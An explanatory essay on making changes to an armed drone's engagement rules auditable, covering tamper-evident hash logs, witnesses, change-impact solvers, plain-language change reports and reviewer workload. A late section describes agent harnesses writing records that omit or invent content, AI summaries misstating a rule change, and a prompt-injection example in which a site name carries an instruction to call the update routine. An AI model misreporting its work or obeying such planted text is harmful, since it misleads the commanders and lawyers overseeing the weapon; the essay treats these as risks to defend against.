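The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the hash of an entry from the hash of two joined hashes. Without them, a forger could join two sibling hashes and present the result as an entry, and its hash would match one already in the tree.

Suppose a log has eight entries, the change records of versions 36 to 43. L36 is the leaf for version 36, and so on.

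```
                        R
             ___________|___________
            E                       F
        ____|____               ____|____
       A         B             C         D
     __|__     __|__         __|__     __|__
    L36 L37   L38 L39       L40 L41   L42 L43
```

An investigator has the record of version 42 and a trustworthy copy of the root R, and wants to know whether the record is in the log. The server sends three hashes: L43, C and E. The investigator then calculates:

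1. L42 = *H*(0x00 ‖ record of version 42)
2. D = *H*(0x01 ‖ L42 ‖ L43)
3. F = *H*(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D)
4. R = *H*(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)

If the last result equals the trusted root, the record is in the log exactly as the investigator has it. If anyone has changed the approval time, L42 will be different, and therefore so will D, F and R. To fake a match, the server would need other data with the same hash, which nobody can find if the hash function is sound. The investigator never sees the other seven records, which may concern other operations.

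Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Even a slow radio link can carry this, so a drone could require an inclusion proof with every new rule file and reject any file that is not in the log.

Crosby and Wallach built a working version and filled it with 80 million events by replaying four million real entries from their department's servers twenty times. The proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for the chain. On one processor core, the program added 1,750 events per second and spent 83 per cent of that time on digital signatures. Moving the signing elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500. The program produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 per second for events scattered over the disk.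 Even 32 per second is plenty for an inquiry into one strike, though it is slow for a busy website. These figures come from a 2009 desktop computer.

They also added a way to search the log without trusting the server. Whoever submits an entry can mark it, for example as a change that loosens a limit. In the log's hash tree, a parent node carries the mark if either of its children does, and the mark is included in the node's hash. The server can then list every marked entry and prove that it has left none out. An inspector could request every change that loosened a limit in the past year without reading the other entries, but the list would omit any change that an officer failed to mark.

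### Proving that a newer log extends an older one

An inclusion proof shows only that the log contained a particular entry at a particular moment. A separate calculation, the consistency proof, shows that the log still has everything it had last month.

Suppose an inspector saved the root when the log had six entries, versions 36 to 41. At that size E stood on the left and C on the right, so the root was *H*(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C). The log now has eight entries. The server sends E, C and D, and the inspector makes two calculations:

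old root = *H*(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C)

new root = *H*(0x01 ‖ E ‖ *H*(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D))

If the first matches the saved root and the second matches the current one, the first six entries are unchanged and the log has only grown. If someone had rewritten version 41 in the meantime, C would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. For a million entries the proof takes at most 21 hashes.

The inspector has to store only one root and the number of entries, but someone has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can freely alter the entries beneath it.

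### Two histories for two readers

Both proofs cover only the tree whose root the reader holds, so a dishonest operator can keep two trees. Version 42 could correct a map in the legal adviser's tree but cut the distance from 500 to 300 metres in the drones' tree. Every proof that the legal adviser or a drone requests would still succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss this, and they leave the remedy to other work.

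The two readers can expose this split view by comparing what the log sent them. A log regularly publishes a tree head, a short statement signed by the operator that gives the number of entries, the root and the time. Two signed tree heads with eight entries and different roots prove that the operator kept two histories. Crosby and Wallach wanted every client to pass tree heads to independent auditors, at least one of whom had to be honest. That is hard to arrange for a drone, which may be in contact only with the server that is deceiving it.

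Newer systems therefore collect the evidence before the reader sees the tree head. A witness, a separate party with its own signing key, stores the last tree head it approved. When the log sends a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, gives an example for a log with 20,852,163 entries that contains only the log's name, the number of entries, the root hash, and the signatures of the log and one witness. A drone would carry the witnesses' public keys and ignore any tree head without enough witness signatures.

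If a drone requires signatures from *N* of *M* witnesses, two conflicting tree heads need 2*N* signatures between them, so at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must sign both. If the drone requires three of five, the operator has to corrupt one witness. Requiring four of five means the operator has to corrupt three, but two broken radio links are enough to delay every new rule. Requiring two of five gives no protection, because the operator can show one history to two honest witnesses and a different history to another two.

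Witnesses can also help detect the attack that gittuf's developers set aside, in which a server withholds the newest version and its log entry. An old tree head still has valid signatures, but witnesses can date theirs. IETF's *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024) lists time-stamping among the services witnesses can provide. A drone with a reliable clock could then treat a tree head more than a few hours old as a warning that someone is withholding updates.

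### Experience with public logs

Certificate Transparency has tested these ideas at scale for over a decade. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases, a log published inconsistent tree heads. Ayer traced only one of the 23 failures to a security breach. The rest came mainly from poor design and operation, such as unsuitable storage or a delay between accepting an entry and adding it to the tree.

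That delay matters for weapons. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add the certificate to the tree soon. In six of Ayer's fatal cases, the log never added the certificate. According to the cryptography engineer Valsorda, programs that use newer kinds of log check inclusion proofs instead of promises. A drone should also check inclusion proofs, because if it accepted a promise, it could attack under a rule that never reaches the log.

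The property that stops a forger from changing a log also stops its operator from repairing it, so one wrong bit can force the operator to freeze or retire the whole log. In the log Yeti 2022, one bit of a leaf hash was wrong, probably because of a cosmic ray or a similar hardware fault. *How CT logs fail* explains that the operator couldn't find an entry to match the wrong hash, and couldn't correct the hash because it had already published a tree head that included it. The log became read-only. DigiCert (2023) had to retire Nessie2024 after a single bit flipped in entry 65,051,339.

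Copies kept elsewhere can sometimes be used to restore a corrupted log. In 2022 the log Oak 2022 turned out to have 370 corrupted entries, and Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022) describes how its staff recovered the correct data from a mirror that Google kept. A military log would need mirrors too, and a second log ready to take over. Without a second log, a faulty memory chip could leave a drone that accepts only logged rules stuck with an old limit.

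Logs can also reveal a change aimed at a single device. In the San Bernardino dispute, the FBI wanted Apple to write special software for a gunman's iPhone. *Follow up from weekly meet*, a 2026 message to the Sigsum logging project's mailing list, argues that a strong transparency log for iPhone updates would have let outsiders monitor the case. Similarly, if drones accept only logged configurations, nobody can give one drone looser rules without leaving an entry that an inspector can find.

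### Witnesses for secret rules

Armed forces can't publish their rules of engagement the way certification authorities publish certificates, but witnesses don't need to read the rules. Witnesses handle only tree heads and consistency proofs, which consist of numbers and hashes, so they don't need clearance to see the rules, and someone spying on a witness would learn little.

An inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside a ministry or armed force, is an obvious candidate. The office already has secure communications and legal powers, but it usually answers to the same minister as the commanders it checks. Another branch of the armed forces has staff on duty at night, but it usually answers to that minister too. A court is more independent but isn't set up to respond to a machine every few minutes. It could instead store one tree head a day, which would still limit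 undetected rewriting to the entries made since the last one. The government that owns the drones would find an ally hardest to pressure. If the ally's own unit runs the clinic, the ally also has a direct interest in an honest record.

A mix of witnesses is safer than any one kind. Slides from a 2024 talk, published by the cryptographers' association IACR, describe the witness network as the part of the system "you can't build alone". If a ministry runs the log and controls all five witnesses, it effectively has only one.

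However, the number of new entries still reveals some information. An ally that sees forty in one night may guess that an offensive is coming. The operator can hide such changes in activity by publishing tree heads at fixed times and adding meaningless entries on quiet days, so that the log always grows at the same rate.

A ministry can go further and publish the root. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing it in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places preserve the paper and nobody can alter every copy. The time-stamping company Surety did this. NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future* quotes Haber on a printed number that depends on every request Surety has received since 1995. Printing one such number a day would commit the ministry to the content of every secret rule change without revealing any of them.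 If the ministry declassifies version 42 twenty years later, historians can check it against the old newspaper.

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record. An adversary who knows the record's format and can fill in most of the fields might need to try only a thousand distances, from 1 to 1,000 metres, and a laptop can hash them all in an instant. Inclusion proofs create an opportunity for this attack, because the proof for version 42 includes L43, the hash of somebody else's record. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents the attack, as long as the number is kept as secret as the record. Anyone who later receives both can recompute the hash.

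Hash functions and signature methods also weaken as computers improve. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew a time-stamp. Before the old method fails, the owner uses a newer one to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta had thought that renewing the certificate alone was enough. They corrected this in their 1992 paper with Bayer, because once someone can produce two documents with the same hash, the old certificate fits both.

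Drones carry logs, and the enemy may capture a drone. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method, requiring little computation, that prevents an attacker who seizes the machine from reading entries made before the capture, or from changing or deleting them without detection. The usual technique is to compute a new secret key after every entry and erase the old one, so the captured machine no longer has the keys for earlier entries. The method doesn't protect entries made after the capture.

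### False and missing entries

A log of this kind can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was true or that every change was entered. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client could insert garbage, which their log would preserve like any other entry. Witnesses don't fill this gap. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* gives the example of a log of device software, where a witness can't tell whether an entry is legitimate. Someone else, such as a military lawyer with the right clearance, has to read the entries.

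The best measurements of this gap come from studies of AI agents, which may soon draft rule changes. Kainan and Hershman want investigators to rely on the logs of an agent's sessions. Those logs usually come from the harness, the program that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. They may be the only account of what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether an outsider can check such a record without trusting the program that wrote it.

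One study examined sixteen agent frameworks for records an outsider could check, and none passed. Thirteen kept no such record. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing file and line. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the remaining one partial credit. Human reviewers checked a sample of the study's other criteria but not this one.

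Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added an invented sentence. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. In 19 of 28 other runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran exactly as released, also left out tool calls that the model had made.

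Careful reading did not solve the problem of altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then showed the original and altered versions separately to three AI models and a panel of people.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
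| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Stronger models have appeared since, but a better reader still has only one account of the run and nothing to compare it with.

The method that worked used a separate program, outside the harness's control, to record every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Simple rules then compared this record with the harness's own to find what the harness had omitted or fabricated. In 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no fabrications in the unaltered records, and the omissions it reported in 15 of them were real omissions by SWE-agent. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but its results on false alarms were less clear because the team had written some of the exceptions after seeing the records.

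The second writer can also record false information. When a harness sent the model the same false claim that it put in the record, the claim entered the message log too. Only the process log revealed the falsehood, by showing that a test had failed. The trials covered five harnesses and fourteen short programming tasks, none of them military. Whoever runs the second writer could also falsify its log. To rule that out in one set of runs, the team obtained the model company's own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched.

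For a drone fleet, the second writer could be a device at the point where each drone loads its configuration, and an office that doesn't run the main log could keep the device's records. A configuration on the device's list but missing from the log would reveal a change made through the maintenance socket. An entry in the log but missing from the list would point to an update that failed to arrive or one that somebody invented later. Neither record would show whether the reason given for a change was true. If someone justified a change by falsely reporting rocket launchers near the clinic, the entry's signatures and proof would still be valid.

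## Change reports that lawyers and commanders can read

A lawyer who finds version 42 in the log still has to work out what it lets the drone do. The usual tool is a text diff, which shows the changed lines. Programmers can often predict the effect of a changed line because they know the program around it, but most legal advisers and commanders don't. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect.

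### What a text diff hides

Here are three possible edits to version 41 of the drone's rules, which set a 500-metre limit around each protected site.

| Edit | Text diff of the rule file | Ground opened to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the distance from 500 m to 300 m | One line | About 0.50 km² around each site |
| Rename the settings and reorder them | Every line | None |
| Delete one clinic from the site list | Empty | About 0.79 km² |

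The first figure is the area of the ring between the two circles, π × (0.5² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.50 square kilometres. If the drone's sector has 40 protected sites whose circles don't overlap, the edit opens about 20 square kilometres. Deleting a clinic opens the whole circle, π × 0.5² ≈ 0.79 square kilometres, including the building itself. In each case, the drone may attack in the opened area only if the other four conditions hold.

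If two sites are 600 metres apart, cutting the radius from 500 to 300 metres opens about 0.78 square kilometres rather than 1.01, because the 500-metre circles overlap. Mapping software can calculate this exactly, but nobody could estimate it from a diff.

A diff of the entire repository would show that the clinic was deleted, perhaps among hundreds of routine map corrections, but it would not connect the deletion to the 500-metre rule.

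Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, found the same problem in rules for sharing trade documents. Their sample agreement lets a company's AI agent read some fields of a certificate of origin and not others. The agreement refers to three sensitivity classes, and a separate list assigns each field to a class, much as the drone's rule refers to a site list. They made 90 edits, one at a time, and checked the effect of each on 344,512 possible requests.

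Of the 84 edits to the agreement's text, 15 had no effect. The other six edits did not change the text but moved a field to a less sensitive class. All six allowed requests that had been refused under the agreement, up to 80 for a single edit. A program that searched the text for risky changes missed all six. Lee and Lee constructed these edits themselves, so the results show that such changes can happen, but not how often.

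### Comparing what two versions permit

Change-impact analysis compares the effects of two versions instead of their wording. It starts by writing each version as a logical formula. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two versions of the drone's rule are:

*P*₄₁ = listed ∧ *d* ≥ 500 ∧ *c* ≥ 0.90 ∧ confirmed ∧ *t* < 6

*P*₄₂ = listed ∧ *d* ≥ 300 ∧ *c* ≥ 0.90 ∧ confirmed ∧ *t* < 6

As before, *d* is the distance in metres, *c* the confidence and *t* the time in hours. The attacks that version 42 permits and version 41 forbids are the solutions of

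*P*₄₂ ∧ ¬*P*₄₁

For *P*₄₂ to be true and *P*₄₁ false, all five conditions in version 42 must hold and at least one in version 41 must fail. Four conditions are the same in both versions, so only the distance condition can fail, which means *d* is below 500. The newly permitted attacks are therefore those that meet the other four conditions with *d* at least 300 but below 500 metres. Any attack that version 41 allowed but version 42 forbids would have to satisfy *P*₄₁ ∧ ¬*P*₄₂. This is impossible because *d* would have to be both at least 500 and below 300, so version 42 forbids nothing that version 41 allowed.

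Real rule sets are too long to work through by hand, so a program called a solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a concrete case, such as a listed truck 400 metres from the clinic. If it proves there are none, the new version permits nothing new. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) sets out both formulas and notes that the two versions allow exactly the same things if neither formula has a solution. A reviewer could use that result to approve the reordered file without reading every changed line.

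Because the solver compares outcomes, it also catches the dormant permission in the REGARD example, which took effect once somebody deleted a prohibition.

Change-impact analysis catches the deleted clinic only if the formulas include the site list. The distance *d* then has one value under the old list and another under the new, and the solver looks for places where the old value is below 500 and the new one isn't. It would find the truck at the clinic's gate. If an analyst supplies only the rule file, the solver compares two identical formulas and reports no change. Lee and Lee make this criticism of change-impact analysis, though they did not run it on their own edits. Comparing complete configurations avoids the problem.

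### Margrave and Zelkova

The method comes from computer security, where administrators write policies about who may read or change which files. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a tool that turns a policy into a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the user a student?" Each path through the chart ends in an answer, such as permit or deny. To compare two versions of a policy, Margrave goes through both charts together and labels every path with the old answer and the new one.

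In one example, a university wants to let teaching assistants enter internal marks but not final grades. A careless version of the new policy gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave listed eight combinations that only the new policy permitted, and four involved final grades. An administrator who expected no change to final grades would see the mistake without writing a formal requirement.

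Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working program for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to list. Margrave took about two seconds to load the policy and then compared two versions in 2 milliseconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The chart can grow exponentially in the worst case, but this policy's chart had only 1,133 nodes.

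Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses a similar method on a much larger scale. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that checks whether one policy allows anything that another does not. In the paper's example, the first policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. The second lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Despite that exception, anyone who is not a student can now read the answers. Zelkova completes 99 per cent of such checks in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS runs it many millions of times a day.

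AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced a version that lets customers check whether an updated policy grants any access that the existing one did not. Security teams can automatically approve changes that meet their standards and examine the rest. In an example on its security blog, AWS runs the check whenever someone proposes a change to the main branch. The drone unit could run its comparison at the same point, before the reviewers sign. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that when the software can't determine whether a change grants new access, it fails the change and leaves it for a person to review.

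Some tools also measure how much a change permits. The 2025 paper on synthesising policies uses a specialised solver to count the requests a policy allows. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) applies counting to internet addresses, because treating every address as a separate trusted party can make a policy look public. For the drone, area is more useful than a count, since distance varies continuously. Area can still mislead, because it doesn't show whether half a square kilometre is desert or housing.

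### From computer files to targets

Much of this applies to engagement rules too. The drone's settings are conditions that software can test, and a solver can check every combination of values, including ones no reviewer would think of. The check would be fast enough with either five settings or fifty.

AWS's policy language can compare numbers and does no arithmetic with them, but the drone has to calculate the distance from a target to each site. A weapons version would therefore need either a solver that can handle such geometric calculations or mapping software to do them.

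Armed forces also issue rules in layers. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show that checking each layer separately can give the wrong answer. In their example, a user called Ace wants a photo that belongs to another account. The photo's policy gives access to Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace, so on its own it seems to refuse him. Ace's own policy allows him to fetch the photo. AWS grants the request, because an account can pass its access on to its users. The same kind of dependency arises when a theatre headquarters lets a task force decide which of its drones may attack, so the analysis has to cover both sets of orders at once.

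A formula is also only a model of what the machine does. Barnett and colleagues ran test cases through AWS's real software, their logical model and a program based on the official documentation. The discrepancies led AWS to amend the documentation. The drone's developers would need similar tests. If the drone's software interpreted 300 as feet instead of metres, the real limit would be 91 metres, and comparing the formulas would not reveal the error.

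Uncertainty in the inputs is harder to engineer away. A request to open a computer file comes with an exact user name and file name, but a drone estimates its target's type and position. If the position can be off by 25 metres, a vehicle that appears to be 300 metres from the clinic may be only 275 metres away. The solver treats *d* as the true distance, so a change report should state the likely error.

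Attacks that are each permitted can also add up to something no commander would approve, such as twenty strikes in one street. Lee and Lee acknowledge that checking actions one at a time misses this, and they leave the problem unsolved. No formula can decide whether a particular attack's expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to its military advantage.

AWS can safely refuse a doubtful change because, at worst, someone usually has to wait for a file. But a blocked change to a weapon's rules could leave a patrol without protection. Margrave's approach suits armed forces better because it treats new permissions and new prohibitions as equally important, and a report should always list both.

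### Law and code side by side

A comparison of two rule files can show that a value changed from 500 to 300, but not whether 300 matches the order. Reviewers can check this more easily if the legal text and the code are next to each other.

Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala so that lawyers and programmers can go through a statute together and put each piece of code beside the passage it implements. Catala is built around general rules with exceptions, because legislation usually takes that form. When its designers applied it to French family benefits, they found an error in the official software. Rules of engagement also consist largely of general rules and exceptions, so this structure would suit them. But a drone has to work out its facts from sensor data, while a benefits office starts from declared facts such as income and the number of children.

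Controlled English goes further and makes the text itself the code. It limits vocabulary and grammar so that a computer can translate each sentence in only one way. The drone's rule might read: "The drone may attack a target only if the target is at least 300 metres from every protected site." A lawyer can read this without training, and may therefore assume that "every protected site" means every site the law protects, when it covers only the sites on the list. Each defined term therefore needs a visible link to its definition, with the date the definition last changed.

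*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approach, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which software checks an AI system's actions against legal documents before the system acts. A drafter writes an obligation in ordinary language and may pair it with a clause in code, which doesn't have to restate the text. In the paper's example, the text requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", while the code requires it to check in five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers.

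This approach leaves words such as "reasonable" as they are and uses code to specify some conduct that a machine can check. It therefore avoids the common objection to encoding law that such words don't reduce to rules. A drafting tool suggests clauses from a library, the parties or their legal advisers approve them, and the system records where each clause came from. While the system is running, the code determines what it does. In a later dispute over the parties' rights, the ordinary language prevails unless they have agreed otherwise.

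That order of priority works for a contract, because a court can award money afterwards. For a weapon, it means the drone could carry out an attack that its code allows but its written order forbids. AULA offers a partial safeguard, because a person or an AI model can also judge each proposed act against the text and send doubtful ones to a responsible person. It would be simpler to require the text and the code to match exactly on numbers such as 300 metres, and to use loose pairing only for standards that nobody can encode. A change report should then show both columns and warn the reader when only one has changed.

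Blycha and colleagues apply the idea to military mission plans. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs paragraphs with coded rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and who must be notified. In a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, a search-and-rescue drone flies in the mountains, where it is likely to lose contact. Four clauses run on a chip in the drone, which checks every manoeuvre and blocks any that the clauses don't allow. Two more run on a server, which applies them to the drone's records when the link returns. If headquarters withdraws the mission's authority while the drone is out of contact, the withdrawal reaches the drone only when it reconnects, but the authority also lapses at limits set in the plan.

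The exercise involves no weapon, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal systems to a later paper. They have begun simulations comparing the harm done by AI agents with and without AULA, but have not yet reported results. They warn that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents. They also leave open how to show a person each action and the authority behind it when the system generates actions quickly and in large numbers, a problem change reports must solve.

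### A change report for version 42

The fictional report below fits on one page. It assumes that the northern sector has 40 protected sites whose 500-metre circles don't overlap.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Patrol drones in the northern sector may attack targets 300 m or more from a protected site. The limit was 500 m. |
| What becomes permitted? | Attacks on listed targets at least 300 m but less than 500 m from the nearest protected site, if the other four conditions hold |
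| What becomes forbidden? | Nothing |
| Where? | About 0.50 km² around each of 40 sites, 20 km² in all (map attached) |
| Who lives there? | About 6,200 people, according to the latest census |
| Newly permitted example | A listed truck 400 m from the clinic, identified with 0.93 confidence and confirmed by an operator, two hours after a commander gave the authority |
| Still forbidden | The same truck 250 m from the clinic |
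| What stays the same? | Target list, confidence threshold, human confirmation, six-hour limit, site list, map and recognition model |
| Does the stated reason cover the whole change? | No. The reason concerns rocket launchers near one clinic. The change applies to 40 sites. |
| What must people check themselves? | The legal opinion requires the small warhead. The drone doesn't check which warhead it carries. |
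| When does it start and end? | 14 March, 06:00 UTC, to 17 March, 06:00 UTC. The drone then returns to 500 m by itself. |
| On whose authority? | The combatant commander, Approval Serial Nine |
| How can a reader verify this? | Hashes of both complete configurations, the name and version of the comparison software, and the results of tests on the drone's own software |

The line about the stated reason is the most useful to a lawyer. The change record for version 42 cites launchers 350 to 450 metres from the clinic as the reason, and the text diff shows one changed number. Both are accurate, but neither makes it obvious that the drone is now also allowed to attack closer to 39 other sites. A lawyer who saw this could ask for a narrower edit that keeps the 500-metre limit everywhere except around the clinic, which would open 0.50 square kilometres to attack instead of 20.

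Software can fill in most of the page. It can count the affected sites, draw the map and choose examples from the solver's results. It could also warn that the record names one site while the change affects 40. The lawyer and the commander have to decide whether the reason for the change is good enough for any of those sites.

A solver may return an odd example, such as a truck 499.9 metres from the clinic, that satisfies the formula but is of little use to the reader. The report should include examples near both ends of the new range and, where possible, use real places in the sector. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides on a later version of Margrave, recommends examples over proofs because people shouldn't have to be logicians to use the tool.

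Commanders may also find it hard to say in advance what they want a rule to guarantee. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* notes that few AWS customers have the skills to write formal security requirements. AWS's software therefore works out what a policy allows and shows customers the findings so they can check whether that is what they intended. A change report could likewise include a question for the commander, such as "Did you intend to allow attacks 320 metres from the school?"

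### What is known about the readers

The developers of these tools have given more attention to the analysis than to the people reading it. Fisler and colleagues concede that Margrave's raw output, rows of ones and zeros, is "not yet refined enough for end-users". Brutzman and colleagues describe their encoded naval missions as intelligible to humans but report no test with readers, and neither team tested its work with military lawyers.

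Research on civilian lawyers supports using plain language. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson found in 2023 that American lawyers, like laypeople, understood and remembered contract passages less well when they were written in legal jargon than in simple English. The experiment used contracts rather than changes to rules, and its participants were not working under the pressure of an operation.

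Reviewers who know the language well can also miss what a change does, as McVoy did with the Linux backdoor. Measuring how often this happens is awkward because a realistic test involves sending people harmful changes without warning. Lee and Lee recall that the best-known attempt used software maintainers who had not agreed to take part, and that the researchers withdrew the study. Lee and Lee did not test reviewers themselves, and when their software flags an edit, they count it as sent for review, not as caught.

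An armed force could test the change report on volunteer military lawyers. Half would get the text diff of version 42, and half would get the change report. Each lawyer would then decide whether the drone may attack each of ten vehicles, some near the clinic and some near other sites. A second round could use the deleted clinic. Comparing the two groups' shares of wrong answers would show whether the report works, and the errors themselves would show which lines people misread.

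### AI-written summaries

An AI model's summary of the diff and the change record can be clear but wrong. It might read, "This update reduces the protected distance around the clinic to 300 metres because of nearby rocket launchers." That closely follows the stated reason, but the update reduces the distance around all 40 sites. A summary could also reverse the direction of a change, or leave out the site list because the model never received it.

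A second AI model may not catch such mistakes. When Dai and colleagues asked three models to spot altered records of AI agents' work, two missed about half. Someone could also manipulate the summary. Lee and Lee assume that any text an AI agent reads, even a table's column name, may carry hidden instructions. In the drone's files, the name of a protected site could contain an instruction to describe the update as routine.

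The safest design takes every number and every "permitted" or "forbidden" from the solver and puts them into fixed sentences. An AI model could still help explain the background, in clearly marked text. To check the explanation, reviewers could give it to someone who has seen nothing else, ask that person to predict the drone's answer in twenty situations, and compare the predictions with the output of the drone's software. A wrong prediction near the other 39 sites would reveal the error in the summary above.

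### Approval without reading

A clear report does no good if the approver signs without opening it. Lee and Lee argue that approval becomes a formality when too few people have to review too many drafts. They did not measure this, but they simulated the workload. Three approvers who could each review 20 drafts per period kept up with 200 organisations that each submitted one draft every five periods. With 500 organisations, the queue kept growing.

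Filtering out harmless changes would give approvers less to review, but a filter that reads only the text will either miss changes that matter or flag harmless ones. Of Lee and Lee's 84 edits to the agreement's text, 69 had a real effect. With a narrow definition of a risky change, their filter missed 33 of these. With a broad definition it missed none, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. Change-impact analysis could help because it can prove that a change has no effect on what the rules permit. Approvers could then spend their time on the other changes.

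Lee and Lee would also limit how many flagged changes one person may approve in a given period, and publish the length of the queue. A commander could then see that reviewers were overloaded before those reviewers started approving every change. In wartime a strict limit could delay an urgent change, so a headquarters would need spare reviewers or the fast approval route for emergencies.

Blycha and colleagues rely more on responsibility. Their system records who approved what, so people remain responsible even for approvals they give without thought. They acknowledge that this doesn't prevent careless approval. Asking approvers a short question before they sign might prevent more of it. The software could show the approver a vehicle 400 metres from a school and ask whether version 42 permits an attack. Somebody who had read only the stated reason would probably answer no. The question has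 to change each time, or approvers will memorise the answer without learning the rule.

### Changes to a learned model

The solver can compare two thresholds, but it can't readily compare two versions of the model that recognises vehicles. The model calculates its confidence from millions of numbers set during training, and no single number stands for "truck" or "ambulance". A text diff would show only that almost every number had changed, so the report has to use tests to show how the versions differ.

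*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes ACtest, a tool that runs requests through a real system under the old and new configurations and lists every request whose result changes. Some of the requests come from logs of past use. A drone unit could adapt this method by using stored images and sensor data from earlier patrols. The drones would have to keep data on targets they rejected as well as those they engaged, because a record of attacks alone contains nothing the old model rejected.

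Suppose the unit tests the old and new models on 4,000 images whose content it knows, and each model accepts 1,000 of them at the 0.90 threshold. The totals would be equal even if the new model accepted 60 images that the old one rejected and rejected 60 that the old one accepted. If 55 of the newly accepted images show rocket launchers and five show farm lorries carrying pipes, the change report should include the five lorry pictures, because a commander can judge them at a glance and could not find them from an overall accuracy score.

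A test that finds no errors also has limits. If the new model accepts none of 300 images of ambulances, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, and it could be higher if those images are not typical of what the drone will encounter. Lee and Lee tested software that removes confidential fields from trade documents before an AI model sees them. It let no confidential information through in 105 ordinary cases, from which they infer a failure rate below roughly 3.5 per cent. It failed in all seven harder cases, where the confidential information was in free text, a scan or another awkward form.

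The test set therefore needs difficult scenes, such as snow, smoke, decoys, damaged vehicles and ambulances with mud over their markings. The report should say how many images of each kind the unit used, so that a lawyer can spot gaps, such as a lack of ambulances at night. Some of the images should stay hidden from the model's developers, who could otherwise adjust the model until it passed.

Tests of this kind cover one fixed model. If a drone keeps learning in the field, its behaviour can drift from that of the tested version without anyone issuing an update. Blycha and colleagues propose tying a weapon's authority to a recorded state of its model, checking that state repeatedly and withdrawing the authority if unauthorised learning occurs. For the patrol drone, the simplest rule would be to switch off learning during operations and treat every retrained model as a new version with its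 own change report.

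## Who must be told of a change

A headquarters that sends out rules as files has to notify people of changes separately, including the operators who need the change report. It also has to decide whether the drone should wait to apply a change until the right people have been told.

### What each recipient needs the notice for

Operators need to know what the drone will do differently and when the change takes effect, so that under version 42 they look for the clinic before confirming a truck as a target. The soldiers the drone protects need to know this too, especially when a limit gets stricter.

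The commander responsible for the weapon can fly it under the new rule, add a restriction or keep it on the ground. To decide, the commander needs the full change report, including the map and the list of affected sites. The notice may also serve later as proof of what the commander knew.

A legal adviser must be told of changes to anything the legal opinion depends on, including things outside the rule file. The opinion on version 42 depends on the warhead, so armourers need a standing instruction to call the adviser before they fit a larger one.

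The authority that issued the rule needs to check that the file correctly implements the order. It also needs to know about restrictions that lower-level commanders add, because too many can defeat the purpose of the operation. Weapons reviewers, the lawyers and engineers who examined the drone before its first use, have to judge whether the new version is still the weapon they cleared, and test results help them do this more than maps do.

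Allies are the easiest to forget. Governments in a coalition often place national restrictions on their own forces. Suppose an ally flies the same drones and its government requires a distance of at least 400 metres. Its drones must obey whichever limit is larger, so their distance should be 500 metres under version 41, where the coalition's limit is 500, and 400 metres under version 42, where it is 300. But the ally may never have written its 400-metre limit into a file, since the coalition's 500 metres already covered it. Version 42 would then reduce the ally's distance to 300 metres and put its operators in breach of their own government's orders. To prevent this, the ally needs the new limit and its start time early enough to add its own condition, but it doesn't need to know where the rocket launchers are.

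Ministers need prompt notice of changes that could cause a political crisis, such as a looser rule near a border or a foreign embassy. Legislators need enough information to notice a trend, such as a limit that has fallen four times in a year, but they rarely need to see individual edits.

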